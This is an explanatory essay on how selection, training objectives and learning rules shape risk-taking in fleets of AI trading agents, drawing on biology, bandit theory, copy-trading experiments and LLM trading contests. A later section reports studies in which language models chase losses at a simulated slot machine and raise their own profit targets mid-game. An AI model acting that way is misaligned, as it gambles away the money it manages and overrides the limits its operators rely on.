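This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only if f equals p. At f = 0.85 the loss is about 0.009 per generation, which leaves the lineage at about 40% of the size of a perfectly matched one after 100 generations. For small mismatches, the loss is roughly

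(f − p)² ÷ (2 × p × (1 − p))

so doubling the mismatch makes it four times as large, as with small errors in a Kelly bettor's estimated edge.

### From seeds to software

The model comes from biology. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) describes animals that choose between two actions. The first yields three offspring in 60% of generations and none in the rest, and the second has the opposite result in every generation. A population that always chooses the first action dies out, and one that splits 60/40 between the two grows fastest. Selection alone produces this split, so the animals do not need to learn or even to have a nervous system.

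Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average reproductive success in return for less variation. The classic example, according to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, is a plant whose seeds germinate in different years. Drought is a common shock for all the seeds that have sprouted, but *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* explains that the dormant ones can survive it and germinate later.

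Brennan and Lo suggest that such selection could explain probability matching, the habit of guessing each side of a biased coin about as often as it comes up. Researchers have observed this habit in ants, fish, pigeons and people. It can help a population that faces shared shocks, but not a person with one bankroll. In Haghani and Dewey's betting game, players who bet on tails were giving up money.

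Shared shocks can also make selection favour caution. A population that always has three offspring per parent grows ninefold in two generations, while one that alternates between two and four grows only eightfold. *The Origin of Risk Aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) shows that risk aversion comes to dominate when reproductive risk is correlated across the population. If each individual's risk is independent, Brennan and Lo find that selection favours the action with the highest average number of offspring, however much that number varies. The same rule for copying successful agents could therefore produce cautious agents when risks are correlated and risk-neutral agents when they are independent.

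Brennan and Lo think the case for maximising growth is stronger in biology than in investment, because the fastest-growing type takes over a population whether or not anyone wants it to. Samuelson's objection applies to investment.

### When one violation ends the deployment

In the basic model, the environment removes only the copies that made the wrong choice. Brennan and colleagues also study the case where one copy's violation ends the deployment for all copies.

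They compare an outright prohibition with agents that learn from experience. The learner takes the doubtful action with probability

(1 + times the action was right) ÷ (1 + β + number of occasions)

where β works like a number of imaginary earlier occasions on which the action was wrong. Another learner starts out 99.9% sure that the action is never right, and drops this belief the first time it sees the action rewarded. The table gives the chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives 139 occasions.

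| Policy | If the action is never right | If the action is right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with β = 1 | below 0.01% | 92% |
| Learner with β = 10,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Learner 99.9% sure the action is wrong | 91% | 0.5% |
| Prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

In the first column, any violation ends the deployment. In the second, the deployment ends if the action is right and no copy takes it. No policy is safe in both cases, so the operator has to judge which is more likely. Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibiting the action when the designer is certain it is never acceptable, and letting the agents learn when the designer is unsure and a single violation would not be fatal. Their agents cannot ask a person or wait for more information, but one of these would often be the best choice for a real agent in doubt.

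Later training on results can also undo a learned rule, and this will appear sooner in large deployments. Suppose a learner with β = 1 has seen a forbidden action punished 1,000 times, then enters a training environment that rewards only profit, where the action always pays. The learner needs another 1,000 occasions before it takes the action half the time. But a single copy will more likely than not have broken the rule within 37 occasions, and in a group of 100 copies, at least one will more likely than not have broken it within about four occasions. A tuner who checks only the copies' typical behaviour could miss this change until one of them has caused a withdrawal.

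### How far the model applies

The 80/20 result depends heavily on the assumption that unsuccessful copies leave no offspring. If copies that take the task action at the wrong time instead keep a tenth of their usual number of offspring, the best share of copies taking the task action rises from 80% to about 89%. If they keep a fifth or more, every copy should take the task action. When a loss is partial, such as a trading loss that costs each copy half its bankroll rather than all of it, the operator should calculate the growth rate from the actual payoffs instead of copying the 80/20 split.

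Software also differs from animals in that an operator can restart an agent from saved weights. Losing every running copy is then only a temporary setback, unless the accounts are empty or the operator has lost permission to run the agent.

The model also treats the lineage as infinitely large, so exactly 80% of copies take the task action. If ten copies each choose at random with these odds, there is an 11% chance that all ten take the task action, and the group dies out in about 2% of generations. An operator with so few copies would do better to assign eight to the task action and two to the other. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* similarly warns that the growth rate alone does not show when bet-hedging helps a finite population.

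Brennan and colleagues also assume that the reward probabilities stay constant and do not depend on what the copies do. Both assumptions often fail in markets. If many copies buy the same asset, their orders raise its price, and if they sell together, they can cause a crash that threatens them all. A learner that gives old and new results equal weight will adapt slowly when the odds change.

The paper's experiments used only small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. When a network learned to predict which action would earn the reward and kept training on its whole history, it chose each action about as often as the environment rewarded it. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own successful actions moved towards always choosing whichever action the environment rewarded more often. Nobody has yet run the experiment the researchers propose for language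 models. If the result carries over to them, ordinary training on each copy's own rewards will push all the copies towards the same choice, and the operator will have to add diversity deliberately.

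## Selecting among agents by their results

An operator who copies the agents that earned the most and shuts down the rest will tend to end up with mostly agents that take large risks, even if those risks don't make money on average.

### Keeping the top performers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 trading agents, half are cautious, with an average return of 5% per period and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The other half are bold, with an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 30 points. Returns in both groups follow a bell curve, and each agent's result is independent of the others.

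A return of 60% is two standard deviations above the bold agents' average, so about 11 of the 500 will beat it by luck. It is eleven standard deviations above the cautious agents' average, so a cautious agent will practically never reach it. An operator who keeps the best ten agents will therefore almost certainly keep ten bold ones. Their returns will have averaged a little over 70%, but in the next period they should average 0%, while the cautious agents that the operator closed would have averaged 5%.

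The outcome depends on how strict the cut is:

| Agents kept | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Best 500 | 278 | 222 |
| Best 200 | 32 | 168 |
| Best 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Best 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best 420 or so agents include equal numbers from the two groups, and any stricter cutoff favours the bold agents. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, new agents copied one of the five most profitable survivors out of twenty. With returns like these, that cutoff would favour bold agents.

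Removing the worst agents has the opposite effect. The worst 100 are also almost all bold, so an operator who closes them is left with about 500 cautious agents and 400 bold ones. An operator who must act on one period's ranking would do better to remove the worst agents than to copy the best, as long as the agents' large losses have had time to occur.

A longer record helps, but slowly. If every agent stakes the same amount each period, so that returns add rather than compound, eight or nine of the top ten will still be bold after 100 periods. The top ten are nearly always all cautious only after about 400 periods.

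The operator can also change what the ranking measures. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) distinguishes three measures of merit: the raw outcome, the outcome adjusted for risk, and a prospective measure of how something would cope with possible futures. In this example, dividing each agent's average return by its standard deviation would fill the top ten places with cautious agents after only 25 periods. But this adjustment fails badly for the gamble that wins 2 with 99% probability and loses 98 otherwise, because most records of 25 such trades would contain only wins and so show no variation. Only a prospective judgment of what the agent might lose would reveal the risk.

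### Winner-take-all contests

Economists have studied a similar problem in evolution. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) uses an evolutionary model to investigate an old conjecture that only risk-takers survive contests with a single winner, such as patent races.

Which of the agents above wins depends on the size of the contest. If one cautious agent competes with one bold agent, the cautious one wins about 57% of the time. If five of each compete and only the best survives, a bold agent wins about 89% of the time. The larger contest favors bold agents because winning it usually takes an extremely good result, which they are more likely to produce.

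In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulated this kind of selection among 100 research labs. A conservative lab succeeded in 80% of rounds and earned one unit of credit for each success. Risky labs succeeded much less often but earned more when they did, and some were more likely to succeed than others. After each round, the oldest lab in a random sample closed, and the lab with the most credit in another sample founded a new lab of its own type.

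When a risky success was worth 10 units, risky labs earned about 0.5 units per round on average, compared with 0.8 for conservative labs, but the two types took over equally often. When a risky success was worth nearly 16 units, the two averages were equal, and risky labs took over in every simulation. Risk-taking also spread more often when O'Connor made selection harsher by choosing each founder from a larger sample.

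But O'Connor also found conditions in which cautious methods spread. Students can usually continue the work of a successful conservative lab, but they may not be able to follow a risky breakthrough with another. When a risky success was worth 7 units and new risky labs drew a fresh success rate instead of inheriting one, conservative labs tended to dominate. Risky labs did better as inheritance became more likely, partly because some were superior and passed their advantage on. The best could average about 1.26 units per round.

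Copying an AI agent's weights and prompt passes on any skill it has, but not its luck. If the bold agents succeeded by luck, their copies will do poorly on average, while copies of the cautious agents keep earning. This slows the spread of boldness but doesn't stop it if the operator keeps only the top performers each period, because a few of the bold copies will be lucky each time.

### Counting every agent started

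Selection also makes the chosen agent look more skilled than it is. If 100 agents with no edge each make 100 even-money bets, the best will win about 62. There is a 94% chance that at least one will win 60 or more. An operator who put that 62% win rate into the Kelly formula without correcting it would stake 24% of the bankroll on each bet. Because the agent has no edge, this would typically shrink the bankroll by about 95% over the next 100 bets.

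To judge the winner, the operator has to know how many agents started. The table gives the number of wins that the best agent would reach less than 5% of the time if no agent had an edge.

| Agents started | Wins needed in 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 10 | 64 |
| 100 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 70 |

An agent with 65 wins is impressive if it was the only one tried, but the best of 1,000 agents would do at least that well by luck alone 83% of the time. The count of agents tried should include prompts that the operator abandoned after a bad week and versions that ran only in simulation, since each was another chance at a lucky record.

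Missing agents can also reverse a comparison between two strategies. Suppose the operator closes any agent that loses more than 20% in the first period. That removes about 126 of the 500 bold agents and practically none of the cautious ones. The 374 remaining bold agents have an average return of about 13%, so a dashboard that shows only running agents will rank the bold strategy well above the cautious one, which averages 5%. Counting every closed agent at its final balance and averaging over all 500 corrects this survivorship bias and returns the bold strategy's average to zero.

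When the final balances are lost, the operator may still be able to put an upper limit on the average. Each closed agent had lost at least 20%, so the 500 bold agents can't have averaged more than about 4.5%, which is below the cautious agents' 5%.

### Training on the best of k attempts

Developers can build a preference for extreme results into a model's training. They often evaluate language models by letting them try a problem several times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

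pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@10 of about 65%. When rewards vary in size, the corresponding measure is max@k, the expected reward of the best of k attempts.

Training on these measures makes sense for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, because failed attempts waste only computing time. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that rewarding the best attempt instead of the average one keeps a model's outputs diverse, which helps it solve more problems. According to *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), pass@k approximates picking the best of k answers if the reward model, the program that scores them, is reliable. Profit on a single trade is not a reliable score, because the most profitable of ten trades may just be the luckiest.

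*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes both measures as risk-seeking and compares a policy with an average reward of 6 to one with an average of 5. If the first always scores 6 and the second scores 0 or 10 with equal probability, the best of two attempts averages 6 for the first and 7.5 for the second. Ordinary training favors the first policy because its average reward is higher, while training on the best of two favors the second. For the trading agents above, the best of ten periods averages about 13% for a cautious agent and 46% for a bold one.

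The bias comes from how such training assigns credit. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that credits each attempt with the amount by which it beats the best of K − 1 others. An attempt that doesn't beat them gets no credit, however bad it is. Three trades that gain 2 and one that loses 98 have the same best result as four trades that gain 2. An agent trained on the best of four would therefore prefer a gamble with a 95% chance of winning 2 and a 5% chance of losing 98 to a certain gain of 1, although the gamble loses 3 on average.

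Takashiro and colleagues improve the method by subtracting a baseline, which they calculate from the other attempts. On one small model, this reduced the variance of the training signal by 77% compared with an earlier method. On five mathematics benchmarks, it also raised pass@256 by 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for another. The baseline doesn't remove the bias, because the objective is still the best result, and once an attempt is the worst of its group, the size of its loss still doesn't affect its credit.

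A cruder version of this training gives every attempt in a group the reward of the best one. It has the further problem of reinforcing bad attempts that happened to share a group with a good one, which Zhang and colleagues call hitchhiking. A trading agent, for example, would be rewarded for losing trades that were grouped with a winning one.

When rewards are simply pass or fail, the bias is less direct. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that on any single prompt, training for pass@k and training for one correct attempt push the model in the same direction. The difference is in how hard they push. Pass@k training multiplies the push from each prompt by

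k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

With ten attempts, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 9, while one that it solves half the time gets about 0.02. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving on the hard ones can make it worse at the easy ones. Barakat and colleagues prove that a single training step can raise pass@k while lowering the success rate of a single attempt, and they illustrate this conflict with experiments in mathematics and coding.

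A trading agent can't discard its losing trades, so its developer should train it on all its results, for example on the growth of the bankroll. The developer should use best-of-k training only for work where the agent can discard its failures before acting.

### People with a league table

A person looking at a ranking may also do the tuning. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) used an experiment with 176 people at the University of Heidelberg to test how rankings affect risk-taking. Participants chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. The safest paid a fixed amount. The riskiest could rise quickly but had a 4% chance in each of 40 periods of crashing to half its starting price, so someone who held it throughout had about an 80% chance of a crash.

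Everyone made this investment twice. Before the second round, the 80 people in the baseline group received no new information. Another 48 saw a list of the baseline group's choices and profits from the first round, with the highest earners at the top. The remaining 48 saw the same list and could also press a button to copy someone on it, which would give them whatever that person earned in the second round.

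| Second round | Chose the riskiest asset |
|---|---|
| No information | 32% |
| Ranked list | 48% |
| Ranked list and copying | 65%, including those who copied someone who had chosen it |

Of the 48 people who could copy, 17 (35%) did so. Twelve of them picked the top earner, and fifteen picked someone who had held the riskiest asset. Earlier choices between simple lotteries suggested that only one of the 48 liked risk enough to want that asset. The more cautious people were the most likely to copy. Of the 48, 29% looked only at the top five names, so they never saw how badly the riskiest asset had turned out for others.

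The copying group nevertheless earned the most on average. The top earner, whom most copiers had followed, unexpectedly switched to a moderate asset in the second round and did well. An operator who judged copying by its profits in this experiment would have concluded that it worked.

Information about others doesn't always lead people to take more risk. In *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets*, Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele (2014) ran markets with two assets, one that paid out in hot weather and one that paid out in cold. Each trader started every one of the ten periods with ten units of one asset and could remove all risk by trading until they held equal amounts of both. The researchers measured exposure as the difference between the two holdings.

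By the last period, traders who could see the portfolios of four peers had an average exposure of 2.96, 36% lower than the 4.60 of traders who saw only their own. Exposure was lowest on average in markets where the lowest earner of each round received a symbolic star. When the star went to the highest earner, exposure was about the same as when traders saw only their own portfolios. The evidence is fairly weak because each condition had only five markets. In market averages over the last five periods, only the condition with a star for the lowest earner differed significantly from the one where traders saw only their own portfolios.

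The Heidelberg list ranked people by profits they had already made, while the Frankfurt traders saw what each peer's portfolio would earn in either kind of weather, including the kind that didn't occur. An operator's dashboard could follow the Frankfurt design by listing the worst results first and showing what each agent would have lost had its largest position gone wrong. Neither experiment involved AI agents, but a person reading such a dashboard would probably be influenced in the same ways.

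### Two contests between models

Public contests between trading models produce league tables of this kind. In the first season of Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, the AI lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, and these figures imply somewhat different final balances.

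| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Protos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The two reports disagree even on which model came fourth. On 27 October, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. Someone who started copying DeepSeek that day would have lost about half their money by the end.

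The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) compared the models with a program that traded the same assets at random, with similar leverage and frequency. In about 10% of simulations, random trading did as well as the best model had done by 27 October. If each random trader has that chance, at least one of six independent random traders would match the best model about 47% of the time. The models' final results were less impressive than those of 27 October.

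Each model also had only one account, so the contest can't separate differences between models from differences between runs of the same model. Nof1's own report, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, says that results were sensitive to small changes in the prompt. If runs of one model typically ended 30 percentage points from their average, it would take about 70 independent runs of each of two models to detect a ten-point difference between them. Runs in the same market over the same two weeks are not independent, so even 70 accounts per model would probably be too few. Grok 4.20 won the next contest, season 1.5, which involved stocks, and was the only model to make a profit, according to Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*.

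The models finished in a different order in a longer test in 2026, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded for six weeks, mainly in currencies. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena, though another passage of the same release lists Kimi K2.5's return as the highest. If Qwen came first in both contests, that is weak evidence of skill, because a model with no advantage would have had a one-in-ten chance of repeating its win. The contests also used different versions of the models in different markets.

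In the Hong Kong test, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and finished near break-even. More risk did not bring higher returns in those six weeks, but if the market had moved the other way, the same leverage might have put DeepSeek or Gemini at the top. HKU Business School itself warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term ability.

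### Rules for copying

An operator who still wants to learn from a fleet's results can, for example, let each agent copy any agent that ranks above it, rather than only the best one. In *Don't follow the leader*, Livan (2019) simulated 200 agents that repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions, each of which suited some agents better than others. An agent was likely to repeat an action that scored well. Otherwise it either copied a randomly chosen agent with a higher total score or tried a random action.

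Total payoffs rose as copying became more common, until about 90% of switches were copies, but the gains went mostly to the top earners. With a lot of copying, the bottom tenth earned less than they would have by switching at random, and the ranking reflected ability less closely. The leading agents also settled on the same action, so in a real fleet a single shock could hurt them all. In Livan's model, an agent always gets the same payoff from the same action. Trading agents' payoffs can vary, so they would also copy actions that had merely been lucky.

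Luck is a problem for any rule based only on which agent did better. Suppose some agents take a guaranteed gain of 1, while others take a gamble that wins 2 with 95% probability and loses 98 otherwise. The gamblers do better in 95% of comparisons, so copying whichever agent did better will spread the gamble, even though it loses 3 on average.

The economist Karl Schlag found a rule that avoids this, called proportional imitation. Each agent observes one other agent and never copies one that did worse. If the other did better, the agent copies it with probability

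(other's result − own result) ÷ largest possible difference

Here the largest possible difference is 100. The two rules give these chances of switching when a cautious agent and a gambler observe each other:

| Rule | Cautious agent takes up the gamble | Gambler takes the certain gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy anyone better | 95% | 5% |
| Proportional imitation | 0.95% | 4.95% |

A gambler rarely switches, but it is almost certain to when it loses 98. The gap between the two chances in the second row is 4 points, the difference between the average results, 1 and −3, divided by 100. This holds for any pair of gambles, because the average amount by which the first beats the second, minus the average amount by which the second beats the first, always equals the difference between their averages. The rule therefore moves a large population towards the higher expected payoff without any agent calculating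 an average. *Which one should I imitate?* (1996) describes the rule as optimal for an agent that observes one other, and derives a variant for agents that observe two.

Proportional imitation is slow. If the operator of the original 1,000 agents sets the largest difference at 200 percentage points, the cautious agents' share will take about 90 periods to grow from 50% to 90%. Assuming a smaller range speeds this up but can be dangerous. If the operator sets the largest difference at 10 percentage points and has agents always switch when the difference is bigger, a cautious agent takes up the gamble 9.5% of the time and a gambler gives it up only 5% of the time, so the gamble spreads again. The range has to include the worst possible loss, even if no agent has suffered it yet.

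The rule also maximises the expected payoff, which may be the wrong objective. If some agents play the coin game at full stake and others hold cash, proportional imitation based on returns will spread the coin game, because its average return is 5% per toss. The operator can instead compare changes in the logarithm of each agent's bankroll. The average change is −0.053 per toss for the coin game and zero for cash, so the agents move towards cash. This version works only if no agent can lose everything in one step, because the rule needs payoffs within a finite range and the logarithm falls without limit as the bankroll approaches zero.

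## Adjusting one agent from its own results

Copying the top earners tends to make a fleet bolder, but an agent that learns only from its own results can easily become too cautious. If it gives up a trade after a bad run, it stops collecting the results that would show whether the run was bad luck.

### The hot stove effect

The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this bias the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

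Suppose an agent can hold cash or stake one unit at a time on an even-money trade that wins 55% of the time. It keeps trading until its losses outnumber its wins, then gives up the trade for good. The gambler's formula gives the chance of ever falling one unit below the start as (1 − p) ÷ p, or 0.45 ÷ 0.55. About 82% of such agents end up holding cash forever, even though the trade makes money on average, and 45% quit after a single attempt.

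If the trade won only 45% of the time, every agent would eventually give it up, and rightly. An agent that overrates a trade keeps making it until the results correct its estimate, but one that underrates a trade stops making it and gets no further results, so its estimate stays too low.

This caution gives little protection against rare large losses. An agent that takes a gamble with a 95% chance of winning 2 and a 5% chance of losing 98 will win 19 times on average before its first loss. It then learns to avoid the gamble, but if it started with 100, it has already lost most of its money. If the chance of losing is only 1%, the gamble is favourable, but there is a 39% chance that the agent's first loss comes within 49 tries, leaving it with a net loss and causing it to give up.

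### Why ε-greedy avoids risk

A common learning rule has the same bias. The rule, called ε-greedy, keeps the average reward of each action so far and chooses as follows:

- with probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest average
- with probability ε, pick any action at random

The random choices are called exploration. Usually ε shrinks over time, for example as 1 ÷ t in round t, but slowly enough that exploration never stops.

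Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied a choice between a safe action, which always pays the same amount, and risky actions, which have symmetric payoffs with the same average or a lower one. They proved that the probability of the rule choosing the safe action tends to 1. This happens even though the rule does not refer to variance, and even if its designer did not intend any caution.

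The proof uses the running total of a risky action's payoffs when the safe action always pays zero. If the total is positive, the risky action has the higher average, so the agent takes it in nearly every round and the total changes quickly. If the total is negative, the agent takes the risky action only when it explores, so the total hardly moves. As a result, the total soon drops out of positive values and then stays negative for a long time. The chance that a symmetric random walk stays above zero for n steps is only about 1 ÷ √(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.6% for 10,000.

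The bias also appears if ε stays constant. With one safe and one risky action of equal average payoff, a risk-neutral rule would take each half the time. The theory of random walks that move at different speeds above and below zero gives these long-run figures for ε-greedy:

| Exploration rate | Chance of taking the risky action |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A tuner who cuts exploration to save money therefore makes the agent more cautious. If the risky action has a higher average reward than the safe one, ε-greedy will eventually settle on it, but this can take a long time. In one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the safe action gave a reward of zero and the risky one gave between −1 and 1.2, and the bias towards the safe action lasted well into the run. A lender can develop the same bias because it gets no repayment data from applicants it turns down.

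### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction gives more weight to results from actions the agent was unlikely to choose, by dividing each reward by the square root of the probability of choosing that action. A reward from an action with a 5% chance is then multiplied by about 4.5, and one from an action with a 95% chance by about 1.03. When the running total is negative, it still moves rarely, but further each time. The variance per round is then equal on both sides of zero, so the total no longer gets stuck.

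They proved that this correction makes the rule risk-neutral for two actions that both average zero, one of them safe, provided ε shrinks more slowly than 1 ÷ √t. The correction failed in a simulation with a third action. The square root is important because dividing by the full probability, the usual way to remove sampling bias, overcorrects here and makes the rule risk-seeking.

The second correction is optimism. The agent adds a bonus to each action's average:

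average reward + ρ × √(log t ÷ times the action was taken)

With ρ = 2, after 1,000 rounds, an action the agent has taken 10 times gets a bonus of about 1.7, and one it has taken 900 times gets about 0.2. The agent therefore eventually retries actions it has rarely taken. If ρ is large enough, the rule is risk-neutral between any number of actions with equal averages. In the simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough, but 0.02 was not.

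Optimism is dangerous if one of the actions can cause ruin, because the bonus leads the agent to try that action again. A trading agent can often do without the bonus. Prices are usually public, so the operator can record what each declined trade would have earned and include it in the average. This removes the hot stove effect without further risk, because the agent gets results from every trade it considered. It works only if the agent's own orders would have been too small to move the price. A vending agent can't do the same, because it never finds out how many customers would have bought a product it didn't stock.

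Even a corrected rule is only risk-neutral. It doesn't determine how much the agent should stake, and a risk-neutral agent in a multiplicative game will stake too much.

### Language models that choose their own bets

A language model can also react to its results without any update rule, because its recent wins and losses are usually in its prompt. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine, starting each with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the player lost 10% of each bet on average and did best by not playing.

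In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, under 32 different prompts. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% with variable bets. Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest rate with variable bets, 72.3%, compared with 0.4% when its bets were fixed.

The models bet a larger share of their money after both losses and wins. With variable bets, the share rose by an average of 58% after one loss and 28% after one win. Some of the rise after losses is automatic, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90. Even with fixed bets, the share rose by about 10% after a loss. Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero, so these figures overstate the average change. The difference between fixed and variable bets persisted for streaks of up to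 five wins or losses.

Variable betting allows larger bets, which could have explained the bankruptcies without any reaction to results, so the researchers gave both kinds of game the same maximum bet. In fixed-bet games the model had to bet the maximum every time, while in variable-bet games it could bet any amount up to the maximum. Across three models and four maximums from $10 to $70, variable betting still led to more bankruptcies, by 7 to 45 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini bet only about $15 to $20 on average even when it could bet $70. It went bankrupt more often because it kept playing, typically for 17 to 20 rounds.

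A further experiment with LLaMA added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets every bet at $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks again every round, up to $100 | 80% |

Bankruptcies rose sharply only when the model could change its bet after seeing the result. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting is dangerous because it lets the model chase its losses. The experiment doesn't fully prove this, because part of the difference may come from the rules of the game. A player who loses a fixed $70 bet has $30 left and can't place another. In a repeat of the comparison, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of the 100 fixed-bet games, and Google's Gemma-2-9B in only 21. But the difference also appeared with a maximum bet of $10, where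 one loss leaves plenty of money for the next bet.

Prompts also mattered in a second task, where the models chose between three losing investments and a safe exit. When the prompt asked a model to set its own profit target, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%, and the model raised its target during nearly half the games. Telling the model to maximise its reward had no such effect. A tuner who wants an agent to stop at a target should therefore set the target in code, where the agent can't change it.

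These models date from 2024 and 2025, and two of them are small. The production agents that Barton and colleagues studied did not react to recent results this way, perhaps because their written strategies and risk sliders kept their bets steadier. Someone tuning an agent can check for streak-driven betting by comparing its stakes after wins and after losses at the same odds.

### Why training on profit favours large stakes

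Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so its effects last after the results are no longer in the prompt. It strengthens behaviour in proportion to the reward, so if an agent in a multiplicative game is trained on the raw gain in money, a few lucky runs get enormous weight.

The coin game from the discussion of objectives shows the problem. Heads adds 50% to the amount staked, and tails removes 40%. The table gives the result of 100 tosses, starting from a bankroll of 100, for an agent that stakes its whole bankroll on each toss and one that stakes a quarter of it, the Kelly amount.

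| Heads | Gain, full stake | Gain, quarter stake | Change in log bankroll, full stake | Change in log bankroll, quarter stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −100 | −80 | −14.4 | −1.6 |
| 50 | −99.5 | +86 | −5.3 | +0.6 |
| 60 | about +4,800 | about +1,600 | +3.9 | +2.9 |

At full stake, the agent can lose at most 100 but can win thousands or millions, so one lucky run outweighs dozens of near-total losses. Measured in logarithms, the gain from that lucky run is smaller than the loss from an ordinary one.

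Baumann, Noorani and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent chose what share of its bankroll to stake on each toss. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the agent 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, starting each run with a bankroll of 100.

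| Reward in training | Median final bankroll | Mean final bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log bankroll | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The agent trained on raw gains lost almost everything in a typical run, about as much as a constant stake of 69% would have lost. Over 100 runs it also had the lowest mean of the three, although its training was meant to maximise the mean. When the researchers ran it a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, well above the 15,883 of the agent trained on logarithms, because the larger sample included enormous wins that were too rare to show up in 100 runs.

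### Rewarding growth

The simplest remedy is to reward the agent for the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. The reward for a toss then depends on the share staked, not on the size of the bankroll, and maximising the average reward also maximises the bankroll's growth rate.

In the experiment, training on logarithms turned a losing agent into a winning one, but the agent didn't find the best stake. The best constant stake, 25%, would give a median of about 50,000 after 1,000 tosses. The trained agent's results are close to those of a constant stake of 10%. Baumann and colleagues report that in some training runs the agent got stuck at a stake of zero. In both cases the agent stakes too little, which is safer than staking too much.

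The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a developer using a log reward has to assign a finite penalty to an empty bankroll. The size of that penalty determines how much risk of ruin the agent will accept. A log reward also can't correct for wrong odds in the training environment. If the simulated bets win more often than the real ones, the agent will learn to stake too much.

The second remedy is for cases where nobody knows the right transformation in advance. Baumann and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

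1. Run the agent once and record how its total reward changes at each step.
2. Fit a smooth curve v(x) that gives the typical squared change when the total is x.
3. Add up 1 ÷ √v(x) over all values from zero to the current total, and reward the agent for increases in this sum.

The third step makes a typical change count equally at every level. If changes are about the same size whatever the total, the method changes only the reward's scale. If changes are proportional to the total, as in the coin game, the sum of 1 ÷ x gives the logarithm. The method can therefore use data to distinguish additive games from multiplicative ones.

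To collect this data in the coin game, the agent staked everything on every toss, which an operator should do only in simulation. The researchers also tried the method on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. It helped slightly in balancing a pole on a cart. When a robot arm was made longer, only the agent trained with the transformation still worked.

*Beyond expected value* mixes the two objectives instead. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, maximise

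(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × growth rate

where λ is between 0 and 1. They estimate the growth rate from the last N rewards by adding them up, taking the Nth root of the size of the sum, and restoring its sign. In simulations of a lunar lander and of a pole on a cart, most values of λ above zero gave a higher median reward than ordinary training, and the mean improved as well. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, the method also learns a winning strategy in the coin game.

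Someone training a trading agent should be careful with this estimate, because the root shrinks large losses as well as large gains. The gamble that wins 2 with 95% probability and loses 98 otherwise loses 3 per trade on average. With N = 2, however, the estimate averages about +0.8, so training on it alone would favour the gamble over doing nothing. The logarithm of the bankroll avoids this problem because it gives large losses more weight.

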